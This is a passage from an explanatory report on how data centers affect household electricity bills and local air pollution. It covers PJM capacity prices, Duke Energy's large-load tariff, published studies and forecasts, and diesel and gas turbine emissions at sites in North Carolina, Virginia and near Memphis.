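By this method, the household pays $27 a month more for capacity than it did two years ago. Its actual bill may have risen by less, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price. The auction price is also per megawatt of "accredited" capacity, which PJM adjusts for each plant's reliability. For 2028, PJM requires only 0.94 megawatts of accredited capacity per megawatt of peak demand, which would reduce that year's $29.25 to $27.50.

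The 2025 price was still in force when Baltimore passed its moratorium. The city's price may have been higher than the one in the table, because PJM treated the BGE area as a separate zone in that auction. PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* explains that such a zone can have an extra charge if it can't import enough power. In the auction for 2028, every zone had the same price.

An estimate for a business provides a check on the calculation. Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy told his followers that a 10-megawatt industrial customer's capacity charge would rise from around $6,000 a month in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported. At the auction prices, 10 megawatts would cost about $8,700 a month in 2024 and $97,500 in 2028. His figures are around 70% of those, which would make sense if the customer drew about 7 megawatts at the system's peak.

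None of this shows how much of the $27 came from data centers. In *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, Howland (2026) reports that PJM's market monitor tied nearly half of the capacity charges in four auctions to them. But in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM's auction design and modeling. PJM also changed how it credits power plants in the auction for 2025, which reduced the supply it counted just as the price jumped.

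#### What the price cap changes

PJM agreed with state governors and FERC to limit the capacity price for four auctions, and the price has reached the limit in all three held so far. While the price stays there, another data center can't raise it but does add to the capacity shortage. The auction for 2028 ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM considers necessary for reliability. PJM now wants to buy the missing capacity separately, which would add to the total cost.

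PJM warns that it doesn't know what generators would have offered without the cap, so the household savings in the table's last row, about $21 a month in 2028, are only a rough estimate.

Baltimore's moratorium could have little effect on capacity prices. When all of PJM has one price, a data center in Virginia or Ohio affects a Baltimore household's capacity costs as much as one of the same size in Baltimore. Even a complete ban in the city would leave residents paying for demand growth elsewhere in the region. The moratorium could prevent some local costs, such as new substations, and it could have more effect on capacity prices if Baltimore again became a separate, more expensive zone.

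### Fixed costs spread over more sales

Many of a utility's costs barely change when it sells more electricity. It has already paid for its existing lines, and it needs roughly the same number of billing clerks. If a new customer helps pay these costs, everyone else's share can fall. This is the best argument that a data center can lower bills, and the effect could be large for a small utility.

If Eric Little's 225-megawatt project in Cumberland County used an average of 70% of its capacity, it would increase PWC's sales by about 69%. If PWC's existing fixed costs were spread evenly over all sales, they would then fall by about 41% per kilowatt-hour.

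The actual reduction would be much smaller. A data center usually takes power at high voltage and doesn't use the poles and wires on residential streets, so its rate would normally exclude their cost. The data center might also get a discount. The calculation also assumes that PWC would need no new plants, power purchases or lines to serve such a large customer, which is hard to believe.

The saving also doesn't reach customers' bills until rates fall, or rise by less than planned. Duke may keep some of the extra revenue between rate cases. At PWC the money would stay with a public utility, but residents would still depend on its managers to pass it on.

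### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff is a set of special rates and contract terms for very large customers, meant to keep their costs off everyone else's bills. Duke, several large technology companies and customer advocacy groups agreed on one in October, according to WSOC TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates* (2026). The state commission approved a revised version on November 16, with these terms as EconoTimes reported them:

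| Term | What it is for | Duke's version for data centers above 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Keeps the customer paying while the utility recovers its costs | At least 15 years, for demand above 100 MW |
| Minimum payment | Covers capacity that the customer reserved but did not use | Billing for at least 75% of contracted demand |
| Contribution | Pays for equipment that only this customer needs | Required for facilities built specifically for the data center |
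| Collateral | Provides money if the customer fails or refuses to pay | Letters of credit for transmission upgrades, and security for the possible exit payment |
| Exit fee | Covers plants that nobody needs once the customer leaves | A possible "stranded-generation" payment when the contract ends; formula undecided |

If PowerHouse contracted for 300 megawatts, Duke would bill it each month for its peak demand or 225 megawatts, whichever was higher. Like the refundable deposit that Duke may ask for, this minimum discourages inflated requests. But Duke may have built enough for 300 megawatts, and if PowerHouse never needs more than 225, it can avoid demand charges on the other 75. The minimum applies only to demand charges, since a data center that uses no energy causes no fuel costs.

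PowerHouse and Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus are large enough for the 15-year requirement. The American Tower project and Digital Realty's city-center project are too small for the tariff to apply. EconoTimes doesn't say whether the new terms cover contracts that customers have already signed. That could matter a great deal, because Duke had signed agreements for 7.8 gigawatts by early November, including some with factories.

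North Carolina's attorney general called the October agreement on the tariff a "massive step forward" (Turner 2026, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff*), although Turner describes it as making large users pay "many of the costs" of serving them, not all. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy argued that the tariff failed to hold data centers accountable, and wanted Duke to track the costs of serving them (Winckler, *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*). That request seems reasonable, because without such records nobody can check later whether the data centers paid their share.

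These terms apply only in North Carolina. Duke also serves South Carolina, where it asked regulators on May 27 to start collecting comments on large new customers (South Carolina Public Service Commission, 2026). Topics for such a proceeding include contract terms, collateral and exit policies (S&P Global, 2025), so the two states could end up with different protections.

### The Fayetteville utility's defense

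Timothy Bryant, who runs PWC, told the Cumberland County commissioners that data center owners pay for the equipment they need and "pay for that new generation" when they need more power. Issac Alfaro, a resident at the same hearing, said he was tired of "persistent false promises of no rate hikes", CityView reported.

Bryant's claim is easiest to believe about equipment. PWC can identify a substation that serves one data center and charge the data center's owner for it before construction starts. The claim is harder to believe about generation, because "pay for" could mean that the owner pays in advance or through monthly bills. In the second case, somebody else carries the risk until the plant is paid off. CityView did not report which one Bryant meant, or whether PWC's tariff has a minimum payment, a contract length or an exit fee. Duke's new terms don't apply to PWC's customers, since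 they cover only Duke's own retail customers.

The main objection is that a power plant can outlast the customer it was built for. A gas plant typically runs for 30 years or more. If a utility recovers the cost evenly over 30 years and the data center leaves after a 15-year contract, half the cost is still unrecovered. Other customers could then have to pay the rest, even if the data center made every payment it owed.

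A utility can reply that the plant still has value. Other customers may need the power by then, or the utility may be able to sell it, and an exit fee can cover some or all of the remaining loss. This is a fairly good answer if a single data center closes in a region growing as fast as Duke expects. It is much weaker if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, because many data centers could then leave at once and the utilities would all be trying to sell their surplus power.

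This risk is greater for PWC because it is smaller than Duke. If PWC built or bought enough power for Little's project and the project closed, PWC would have far more supply than its remaining customers needed. Duke could absorb the loss of 225 megawatts of demand far more easily.

The other objection is that generation costs spread beyond the utility that signs the contract. If PWC bought the extra power from a larger utility instead of building a plant, the new plant might be on that utility's system, and its other customers could pay part of the cost. If PWC then charged the data center everything it was billed for the power, Bryant's statement would be true of Fayetteville's customers but not necessarily of other utilities' customers.

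PJM is trying to solve this problem across its region with a plan to buy the missing capacity. The plan, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), would offer generators contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much their large customers' demand is growing. The companies that supply power in those areas would have to post collateral and keep paying even if they left PJM.

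However, PJM would send the charges to those suppliers, not to the data centers. It told FERC that the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). If a state didn't, a supplier could spread the charge across households, and the division between areas would not help them.

A bad forecast could have made the plan much more expensive. PJM first aimed to buy about 6,800 megawatts, but the target could fall to as little as 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). At the maximum average price, 6,800 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 would cost about $130 million. If PJM had signed contracts for the larger amount, somebody could have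 owed the difference for up to 15 years.

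## Measured effects on electricity bills

Most studies of the years through 2024 find that data centers changed household electric bills by a few dollars a month at most, and some find that data centers lowered bills. The clearest increase came in June 2025, when capacity prices jumped in the PJM region. Data centers may account for $10 to $15 a month of what a household there pays for capacity. Most of the larger numbers in the debate are forecasts.

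The studies report effects in percentages, cents per kilowatt-hour or dollars per megawatt-hour. Unless noted, the conversions below are for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and pays $140, about the average price in North Carolina in 2024. For that household, a 1% increase in rates adds $1.40 to the monthly bill. An extra $1 per megawatt-hour adds $1 if the utility passes on all of it.

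### The claims about bills

Few of the people who complained about bills in May 2026 gave a figure. The NAACP mentioned a surge in Baltimore's BGE bills without giving a figure, and CityView reported no figure from Issac Alfaro, who complained about rate hikes in Cumberland County. Both were talking about past increases, which can have many causes.

Baltimore's moratorium covers data centers of 10 megawatts or more and comes with a nine-month study of their effects, including those on ratepayers, according to Food & Water Watch's *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The council seems to have known that it lacked a measurement of the effect on bills.

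In July, Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the council of Prince George's County, Maryland, said more specifically that residents were "paying higher rates because neighboring jurisdictions already have hyperscale data centers" (Azha, *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*). She meant the data centers in northern Virginia, which is on the same regional grid.

In one national forecast, Goldman Sachs projected in early 2026 that the AI buildout would raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). That would add about $13 a month to a $140 bill.

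### Capacity costs in Baltimore

At PJM's regional auction price, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the system's peak was paying $24.29 a month for capacity when the council voted, about $22 more than a year earlier. That $22 is a rough estimate of how much of Baltimore's increase was for capacity. The increase in BGE's own zone may have been different.

The rest of any increase came from the energy itself, transmission lines and local distribution. If a household's electric bill rose by $40, for example, capacity would account for $22 and these other costs for $18. BGE also sells gas, so a household that looks only at its total bill may be blaming data centers for part of its heating costs.

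David Lapp, who represents Maryland's residential ratepayers as People's Counsel, told Azha that state regulators oversee distribution costs, while federal regulators oversee transmission, capacity and energy. He called moratoriums "useful" because they give both sets of regulators time to write rules that protect households.

#### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers add to the total charges from each auction. For the latest auction, which covers the year from June 2028, it attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges to data centers, or 38%, according to BTW Media. For the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported an estimate of $6.5 billion of $16.4 billion. The estimate across four auctions is $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, which leaves $16.6 billion of $30.8 billion for the first two.

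| Year, starting in June | Total charges | Attributed to data centers | Share | Most this could cost a household at 3 kW, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 together | $30.8 billion | $16.6 billion | 54% | $14.50 on average |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | $12 |
| 2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | $11 |

The last column multiplies the household's capacity charge by the data centers' share. The result is probably too high because the billions are an increase in all customers' charges, including those that data centers will pay. PJM (2026) also cautions that the total is more than customers pay. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) notes that the effect on bills will vary by state, utility and customer.

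For Baltimore, 54% of the $24.29 monthly charge is about $13, so data centers could account for up to $13 of the $22 increase in capacity costs. At least $9 had other causes. PJM attributed the 2025 jump to tighter supply, higher demand and changes in its own rules. The consulting firm E3 likewise found in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that growing demand, mostly from data centers, was only part of the explanation.

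Oriadha's claim holds up fairly well for capacity, because most of PJM has had one price. But the costs the monitor attributes to data centers are mostly for ones that don't exist yet, so households are paying for demand that may never materialize. Of the $6.5 billion in the December auction, about $6.2 billion was for unbuilt data centers that could open by the time the charges take effect. Across the first three auctions, forecast data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the roughly $23 billion attributed to all data centers.

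### Retail prices through 2024

Studies of retail prices cover the whole bill, including any savings from spreading fixed costs over more sales. They mostly find smaller effects than the capacity estimates suggest, but the data in most of them ends before June 2025.

#### Comparing states

Residential electricity rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Utility Dive's account of a 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center that tracks retail prices in every state. The consulting firm Brattle prepared the update. For the same electricity use, a bill that is $140 now would have been about $105 in 2019. Most of the difference is inflation. After adjusting for it, average prices for all customers were 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019. They rose 2.6% in 2025, so nearly all of the real increase came in that year.

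*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review of the research, reports that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity use grew faster generally had smaller price increases. In some of them, prices fell after adjusting for inflation. Utilities were spending mostly on replacing old equipment, and higher sales spread that cost over more electricity. E3 notes that this pattern did not hold in the PJM region.

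This pattern doesn't prove that data centers lower rates. Developers prefer states with cheap, plentiful power, so low prices may attract data centers. The pattern may also be ending. Real prices rose in 2025 in both Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling.

#### Two studies that try to isolate the cause

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to separate the effect of data centers on electricity prices from the effect of prices on where data centers are built. The study comes from EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow interstate highways, so the study uses the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict how much data center capacity the state would add. It argues that, among states with similar populations and economies, the 1947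 plan could affect today's electricity prices only through data centers. If so, any price difference associated with the planned highways reflects the effect of data centers on prices.

The paper found that data centers lowered residential electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. It reports a 3.5% drop for each doubling of data center capacity, but its formula implies 2.4%, because doubling capacity multiplies the price by 2 to the power of −0.035, or 0.976. That would save $3.40 a month on a $140 bill, with an uncertainty range of about $1.40 to $11.

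Highways also attract warehouses and factories, which can spread a utility's fixed costs in the same way, and adjusting for population and economic output may not remove the effect of those businesses. Because the planned highway length never changes, the method can't compare a state with itself over time. The study made that comparison without the highway map and found an effect close to zero. The study is decent evidence against a large average increase before 2025, but weaker evidence that data centers saved households money.

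*Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers University, compares household electric bills in ZIP codes with and without a data center, using data on 2,277 data centers and bills in 24 states from 2014 to 2024. The researchers first estimated that bills were $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average bill of about $164. When they compared only places that had similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to $0.90, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

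Regulators usually set rates for a utility's whole territory, not for a ZIP code, so the researchers repeated the analysis by utility. They found an increase of $0.35 a month when they weighted every utility equally and a decrease of about $2 when they gave more weight to utilities with more households. Neither differed clearly from zero. Some bills rose four or five years after a data center opened, about how long costs can take to show up in rates, but this pattern was not clear at the utility level.

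#### A study with the opposite result

Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026) found much larger effects in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*. They studied the period since the AI boom began, matched data centers to the utilities that serve them, and used the fiber networks that existed before the boom to help isolate the data centers' effect on prices. A single hyperscale data center raised local electricity prices by 4%, and ten raised them by 13%. If those averages applied to the $140 bill, the increases would be $5.60 and about $18 a month. Prices rose more for households than for businesses.

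Both this study and EPRI's use the locations of fiber-optic lines, but their results differ on whether prices rose or fell. Timing is one likely reason, because the newer study focuses on the years when data centers became much larger. Watten and colleagues found a saving half as large when they limited their data to 2019 through 2024. Geography is another likely reason, because a state average combines utilities that serve many data centers with utilities that serve none, so it can hide a local increase.

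### Virginia's audit and what followed

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use over 20% of its electricity. In 2024 the legislature's audit agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, examined whether other customers were subsidizing data centers. It found that "current rates appropriately allocate costs" to the customers responsible for them, as quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank. E3, which did the underlying study, found no evidence that data centers had shifted costs to households or small businesses.

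People on both sides of the debate can misuse this finding because the audit examined whether data centers were paying their share, not whether they had made electricity more expensive for everyone. The audit also warned that data centers could put upward pressure on future residential bills unless Virginia changed its rates, so its finding about past rates does not necessarily apply to later ones.

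Since the audit, an analysis cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues has found that utilities charged ratepayers in seven PJM states, including Virginia, $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit, because data centers are also ratepayers and pay part of these charges. But it suggests that connection costs are too large for a review of older rates to be conclusive.

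The review also cites a study of data centers in four states, including Virginia, that found they paid at least what it cost to serve them. For a typical 100-megawatt site, the surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025. If a utility passed all of it on to a million households, each would save 28 cents a month.

### Wholesale prices, past and future

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, estimates how data centers have affected wholesale energy prices, which are separate from capacity prices. Its model simulates running the cheapest available power plants in each region, hour by hour, with and without data centers' estimated demand. Nobody outside the companies knows how heavily most data centers are used, so the economists tried four levels of use.

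By September 2025, data centers had raised the average wholesale price by $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour, which would cost the household $0.50 to $2 a month. *Processing Power* estimates the increase over the whole period from 2021 at 2 to 6%, though another version of its abstract gives 3 to 5%.

In the region that covers most of Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%. In Texas, which has the second-most data center capacity, it was less than $1, probably because developers there had built so many new power plants.

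The model leaves out the fixed costs of plants and lines, which data centers can raise or lower. It also treats the power plants as given, so it can't show how many plants owners built or kept open because of data centers. It is better at measuring what happens when demand outpaces supply than at estimating the effect on a whole bill.

Prices can also rise at some points on the grid when lines are too full to bring in cheaper power. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that this congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the first year after a connection point got its first data center, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. That equals $2.30 a month for a household that uses one megawatt-hour a month, but the household would pay less if its utility also bought power elsewhere.

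#### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The Dallas Fed model gives much higher numbers for the future. If companies built at most about 60% of what they have announced, wholesale prices in 2028 would be $5 to $20 per megawatt-hour higher than without data centers. If every announced project opened and ran at full power all the time, which Kay and colleagues consider highly implausible, the increase could reach $40. For a household that uses one megawatt-hour a month, that would be $40 a month.

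*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of data centers on household electricity costs in Texas in 2030. It assumes that all 371 data centers announced there open and together draw nearly 38.9 gigawatts around the clock, and it calculates which plants and lines would be cheapest to add. In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 a month. About $11.20 of that comes from higher wholesale prices and $5.20 from new transmission.

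If companies can build gas plants next to the data centers, the increase falls to $9.20. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from $12.80 to $22.60.

Many of the 371 projects will probably never open, but the forecast increase would not shrink in proportion to the number cancelled. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase would still be $6.70 a month, more than half of the full amount.

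### Why the estimates disagree

The table gives the main results for the same household. The estimates overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up.

| Source | Place and period | Type | Effect on a monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | United States, 2015–2024 | Statistical study | $3.40 lower for each doubling of data center capacity |
| NJSPL | 24 states, 2014–2024 | Statistical study | From $2 lower to $2.09 higher, on the bills in its sample |
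| Scalera and colleagues | United States, since the AI boom began | Statistical study | $5.60 higher for one hyperscale site |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, late 2025 | Model of past prices | $0.50 to $2 higher |
| Kay and colleagues | Virginia and the Carolinas, through September 2025 | Model of past prices | About $5 higher |
| Monitoring Analytics, via BTW Media and Utility Dive | PJM, 2025–2028 | Estimate from auction results | Up to $11 to $14.50 higher, capacity only |
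| Goldman Sachs, via Fortune | United States, 2026–2028 | Forecast | About $13 higher |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, 2028 | Forecast | $5 to $20 higher, or up to $40 in the extreme case |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer 2030 | Forecast | $16.40 higher |

Much of the disagreement is between past data and forecasts. In Texas, data centers had added less than $1 a month to electricity bills by 2025, but the forecast for 2030 is $16.40. Both figures could be right, because developers had added supply quickly enough to absorb the earlier data centers, while the 2030 scenario adds 33 to 38 gigawatts of demand at all hours to a grid whose existing demand ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts.

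Spare capacity probably affects bills more than the number of data centers does. Watten and colleagues argue that in most of the country, serving new demand used to cost less than the current average, because utilities had room on their lines and new plants were often cheaper than old ones. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. In PJM, investors also hesitate to build plants while data center growth and market rules remain uncertain, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

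The studies also compare different places, and some comparisons can't detect a regional increase. When PJM's capacity price rises, bills go up in ZIP codes with and without data centers, so comparing the two groups will show little difference even if data centers caused the whole increase. NJSPL acknowledges this and considers the regional market a bigger risk for New Jersey than any single data center.

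### Other reasons bills rose

In several states, other costs have added far more to electricity bills than data centers have in any past estimate. The table uses figures collected by Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

| Cause | Place | Cost for 1,000 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing and paying for wildfires | California | About $40 |
| Credits for homes with rooftop solar | California | Up to $25 |
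| 2024 hurricanes | Florida | $12 to $32 |
| 2024 winter storms | Central Maine Power | About $20 for the average customer |
| State requirements to buy solar power | Some states | $2.50 on average |

Replacing old equipment is a more widespread cause of higher bills. Utilities spent $50.9 billion on local poles, wires and related equipment in 2023, 160% more than in 2003. Most of that money went to replacing and strengthening existing systems, and relatively little to reaching new areas. About 70% of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old.

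The effect of gas prices is harder to separate from the effect of data centers. Gas plants generate 43% of the country's electricity and often set the wholesale price, so a data center raises other customers' costs more when gas is expensive. In the Dallas Fed model, data centers added $1 to $5 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices in the summer of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices. That was more than they added in 2025. Some of the increase resulted from gas prices and data center demand together, so any exact split between the two would be arbitrary.

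### What this means for Charlotte

Charlotte is outside PJM, so the capacity estimates don't apply there. Its residents face an increase from Duke Energy that will reach $11.19 a month in 2028. EconoTimes did not break down that increase by cause.

Duke's figures suggest that data centers already in operation account for little of the $11.19 increase. In May they made up less than 1% of Duke's peak demand. If costs follow peak demand, serving them accounts for no more than 1% of Duke's total costs, the equivalent of $1.40 on a $140 bill, and the data centers pay at least part of that themselves.

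Data centers that haven't opened could account for more of the increase. A utility may begin charging for lines and substations before the customers that need them are using much power. Duke had 5 gigawatts of data centers under construction in its territory in May. To work out their share of the increase, regulators would need to know which projects Duke would have built anyway. The cost records that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wants Duke to keep would help with this.

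The national studies imply different effects on bills in Charlotte. At the average effect Scalera and colleagues found, one hyperscale campus like PowerHouse would add $5.60 a month to a $140 bill. They also found that nonprofit utilities, surplus energy and competition among electricity sellers may reduce the effect. Duke is a for-profit company and its household customers can't choose another supplier, so Charlotte lacks at least two of these protections. Fayetteville does have a nonprofit utility, because the city owns it.

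The $5 estimate for Virginia and the Carolinas is probably too high for Duke's customers. It is based on the cost of running the most expensive plant needed in each hour, while Duke's customers pay the utility's actual fuel costs. Northern Virginia's data centers also account for much of the region's demand.

EPRI's finding of lower bills depends on new supply being cheaper than the current average. Duke plans to add thousands of megawatts of new gas plants while turbines are scarce and expensive, so the past decade's savings are a poor guide to the next decade. Whether PowerHouse raises other customers' bills will depend heavily on how much of the new plants' cost Duke's tariff assigns to PowerHouse.

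## Diesel generator emissions, permitted and actual

When the grid fails, batteries keep a data center's servers running while its diesel generators start. The generators then power the site until grid power returns. Diesel engines start quickly and run on fuel stored beside them.

Residents in Charlotte and Lysander complained about the diesel generators. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine particles (PM2.5), which can get deep into the lungs and into the bloodstream. The emissions figure available before a site opens is usually its potential to emit, the most it could release in a year under its permit. Actual emissions depend on how long the engines run, and most run for very few hours.

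### Amazon's permit in Richmond County

Amazon is building a 21-building data center near Hamlet, in Richmond County, North Carolina. In August the state's Department of Environmental Quality, NCDEQ (2026), issued an air permit for 588 emergency engines there. The draft permit covered 592 engines. Their total capacity was 1,600 megawatts according to WHQR, or about 2.7 megawatts per engine.

The draft permit would have let the engines emit 249.9 US tons (of 2,000 pounds) of NOx and 97.88 tons of fine particles a year, according to the North Carolina League of Conservation Voters' *Technical Comments Opposing Amazon's and Duke Energy's Draft Permits* (2026). NCDEQ's announcement of the final permit doesn't give a tonnage or a limit on operating hours, so the calculations below use the draft's 249.9 tons.

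That number is a limit Amazon accepted, not a forecast. It is just below 250 tons, the level at which the North Carolina project would have needed a longer environmental review, according to Inside Climate News' *Inside the Secretive Deal for a $10 Billion Data Center*. Amazon's planned site in Frederick, Maryland, has 92 generators of nearly the same size, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* (2026). That site must stay under 25 tons because the department applies a lower threshold there. The limits work out to 0.27 tons per generator in Maryland and 0.43 in North Carolina.

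A second permit covers 57 diesel engines that Duke Energy will run on Amazon's property for up to a year, until the site connects to the grid. The draft permit limited them to 39.9 tons of NOx and 6.06 million gallons of fuel. At about 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, typical for large diesel engines, that fuel would supply an average of only 10 megawatts over the year.

The two NOx limits add up to 289.8 tons, which is over the 250-ton threshold. The Southern Environmental Law Center and nearly 40 other groups argued that the state should treat all the engines as one major source, S&P Global reported. NCDEQ answered that different companies control the engines, that they won't normally run at the same time, and that a combined permit could lead to higher emissions. The last point is true because a major source doesn't have to stay below the threshold. But the longer major-source review could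 have required measurements of existing air quality, which would be useful because the nearest government air monitor is 30 miles from the site.

### How long the engines run

Federal rules do not limit how long an emergency generator can run during an emergency, according to a permit from Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator. To calculate a generator's potential to emit, regulators often assume it runs 500 hours a year unless the operator accepts a lower limit.

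Generators usually run for far fewer hours than their permits allow. *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a presentation to a Pennsylvania state committee, put testing at about 10 hours a year per generator, mostly in runs of less than 30 minutes. Outages add few hours in Virginia. Most operators there had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours, according to a legislative report quoted in Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*.

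*Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) gives a much higher range of 50 to 150 hours a year from monthly testing. Each test would have to last about 4 to 12 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

Vantage Data Centers' VA2 campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 42 diesel engines of 2.75 megawatts each, and they emitted 17.7 tons of NOx in 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026).

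The engines meet the federal Tier 2 standard, which for engines this large allows 6.4 grams of NOx and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. If they emitted 6.4 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, they would produce 17.7 tons by running about 22 hours each at full load. They may have run longer at lighter loads.

The stricter Tier 4 standard allows 0.67 grams of NOx, about 90% less, and lowers the particle limit from 0.20 grams to 0.03. Engines usually meet it with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution into the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Amazon told S&P Global that its controls in Richmond County would cut NOx by at least 90% and particles by 70%.

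The next table applies both limits to all 588 of Amazon's engines, running at full load.

| Hours per engine | Where the hours come from | NOx at the Tier 2 limit (tons a year) | NOx at the Tier 4 limit (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Testing only (Barnes) | 110 | 12 |
| 15 | Testing and one five-hour outage | 170 | 18 |
| 22 | Estimate for Vantage's engines in 2025 | 250 | 26 |
| 50 | Low end of the Texas study's range | 560 | 59 |

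Without the extra controls, Amazon's engines would use up their NOx limit in about 22 hours. With them, the engines could run for about 213 hours each, and if they ran as many hours as Vantage's, they would emit about a tenth of what the draft allowed. If the controls work, it is therefore reasonable for NCDEQ to expect actual emissions to be "far below" the worst case.

SCR catalysts may work less well in tests than in outages, because they have to be hot to work and a test of less than 30 minutes can end before they warm up. The League of Conservation Voters also objected that the draft required emissions testing of only one engine per building each year, which would be 21 of the 588.

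If its generators carried the full load for 22 hours a year, a 300-megawatt campus like PowerHouse would emit about 47 tons of NOx at the Tier 2 limit and 5 tons at the Tier 4 limit. To reduce generator exhaust, a council would probably gain more by asking which engines a developer plans to install than how many.

Virginia has about 9,000 data center generators, around 8,000 of them Tier 2. In April 2026, Virginia DEQ revised the pollution controls it expects on new generators. According to Oil & Gas Watch, developers had filed 19 applications under the older standard, for 2.8 gigawatts of generators that could emit up to 671 tons of NOx a year. The new standard could have cut that maximum by more than half.

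### Running generators to help the grid

Under PJM's planned rules, some large customers would agree to cut their demand at peak hours. A data center could do this by pausing some computing, using batteries or starting its diesel generators. Running the generators would relieve the grid but add to local pollution.

Federal rules allow emergency generators up to 50 hours of non-emergency use a year, and the EPA allows some of that use to support the grid. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the health costs of AI, suggests that data centers might eventually rely on backup generators for 15 days, or 360 hours, a year. Amazon's engines would emit about 420 tons of NOx in that time even at the Tier 4 limit, so the draft permit would not have allowed that much use.

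Annual tonnage also understates the problem with this kind of use. Operators can spread testing over the year, but a grid shortage could start hundreds of generators in the same county at once. Shortages often come on hot afternoons, when sunlight and heat turn NOx into ozone fastest.

Virginia has also considered letting operators run generators when a utility schedules an outage, for instance to upgrade a line. Operators would have to show that they need the generators and tell the state which ones they plan to use and for how long, according to the National Law Review. DEQ told Inside Climate News that data centers would still have to stay within their permitted emissions.

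### Gas turbines that run all day

Speakers in Charlotte also mentioned the xAI data center in Memphis, but its pollution comes mainly from gas turbines that supply its everyday power. A few data centers generate their own electricity this way because they can't get enough from the grid yet.

Vantage's VA2 campus has both turbines and diesel engines. Its eight turbines ran an average of about 6,000 hours each in 2025 and emitted 27.0 tons of NOx. The diesel engines emitted 17.7 tons, though they probably ran only a few dozen hours each. The turbines emit much less NOx per hour because they have SCR, but they accounted for 38.4 of the site's 38.9 tons of fine particles. DEQ calculated the particle figure from the turbines' permitted rate, not from a stack test, so the true amount may be lower.

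The turbines near Memphis, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, are far more numerous, and most lack SCR. They power Colossus 2, a data center owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, put their capacity at about 1.8 gigawatts in July. Mississippi treated the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, exempt from the emission limits in a power plant permit.

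Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines emitted 216 kilograms of NOx an hour from April to July, a rate of about 2,100 US tons a year. That is more than eight times the draft limit for Amazon's 588 generators. Turbines without SCR produced about 78% of the electricity and 98% of the NOx. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) found that only 14 of the 69 turbines had SCR as of late July and that emissions were far above what the permit would suggest.

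Southaven is therefore a fair warning about a campus that plans to generate its own power without SCR, but it is weak evidence about one that buys power from Duke and keeps diesel engines for outages.

### What air monitors found

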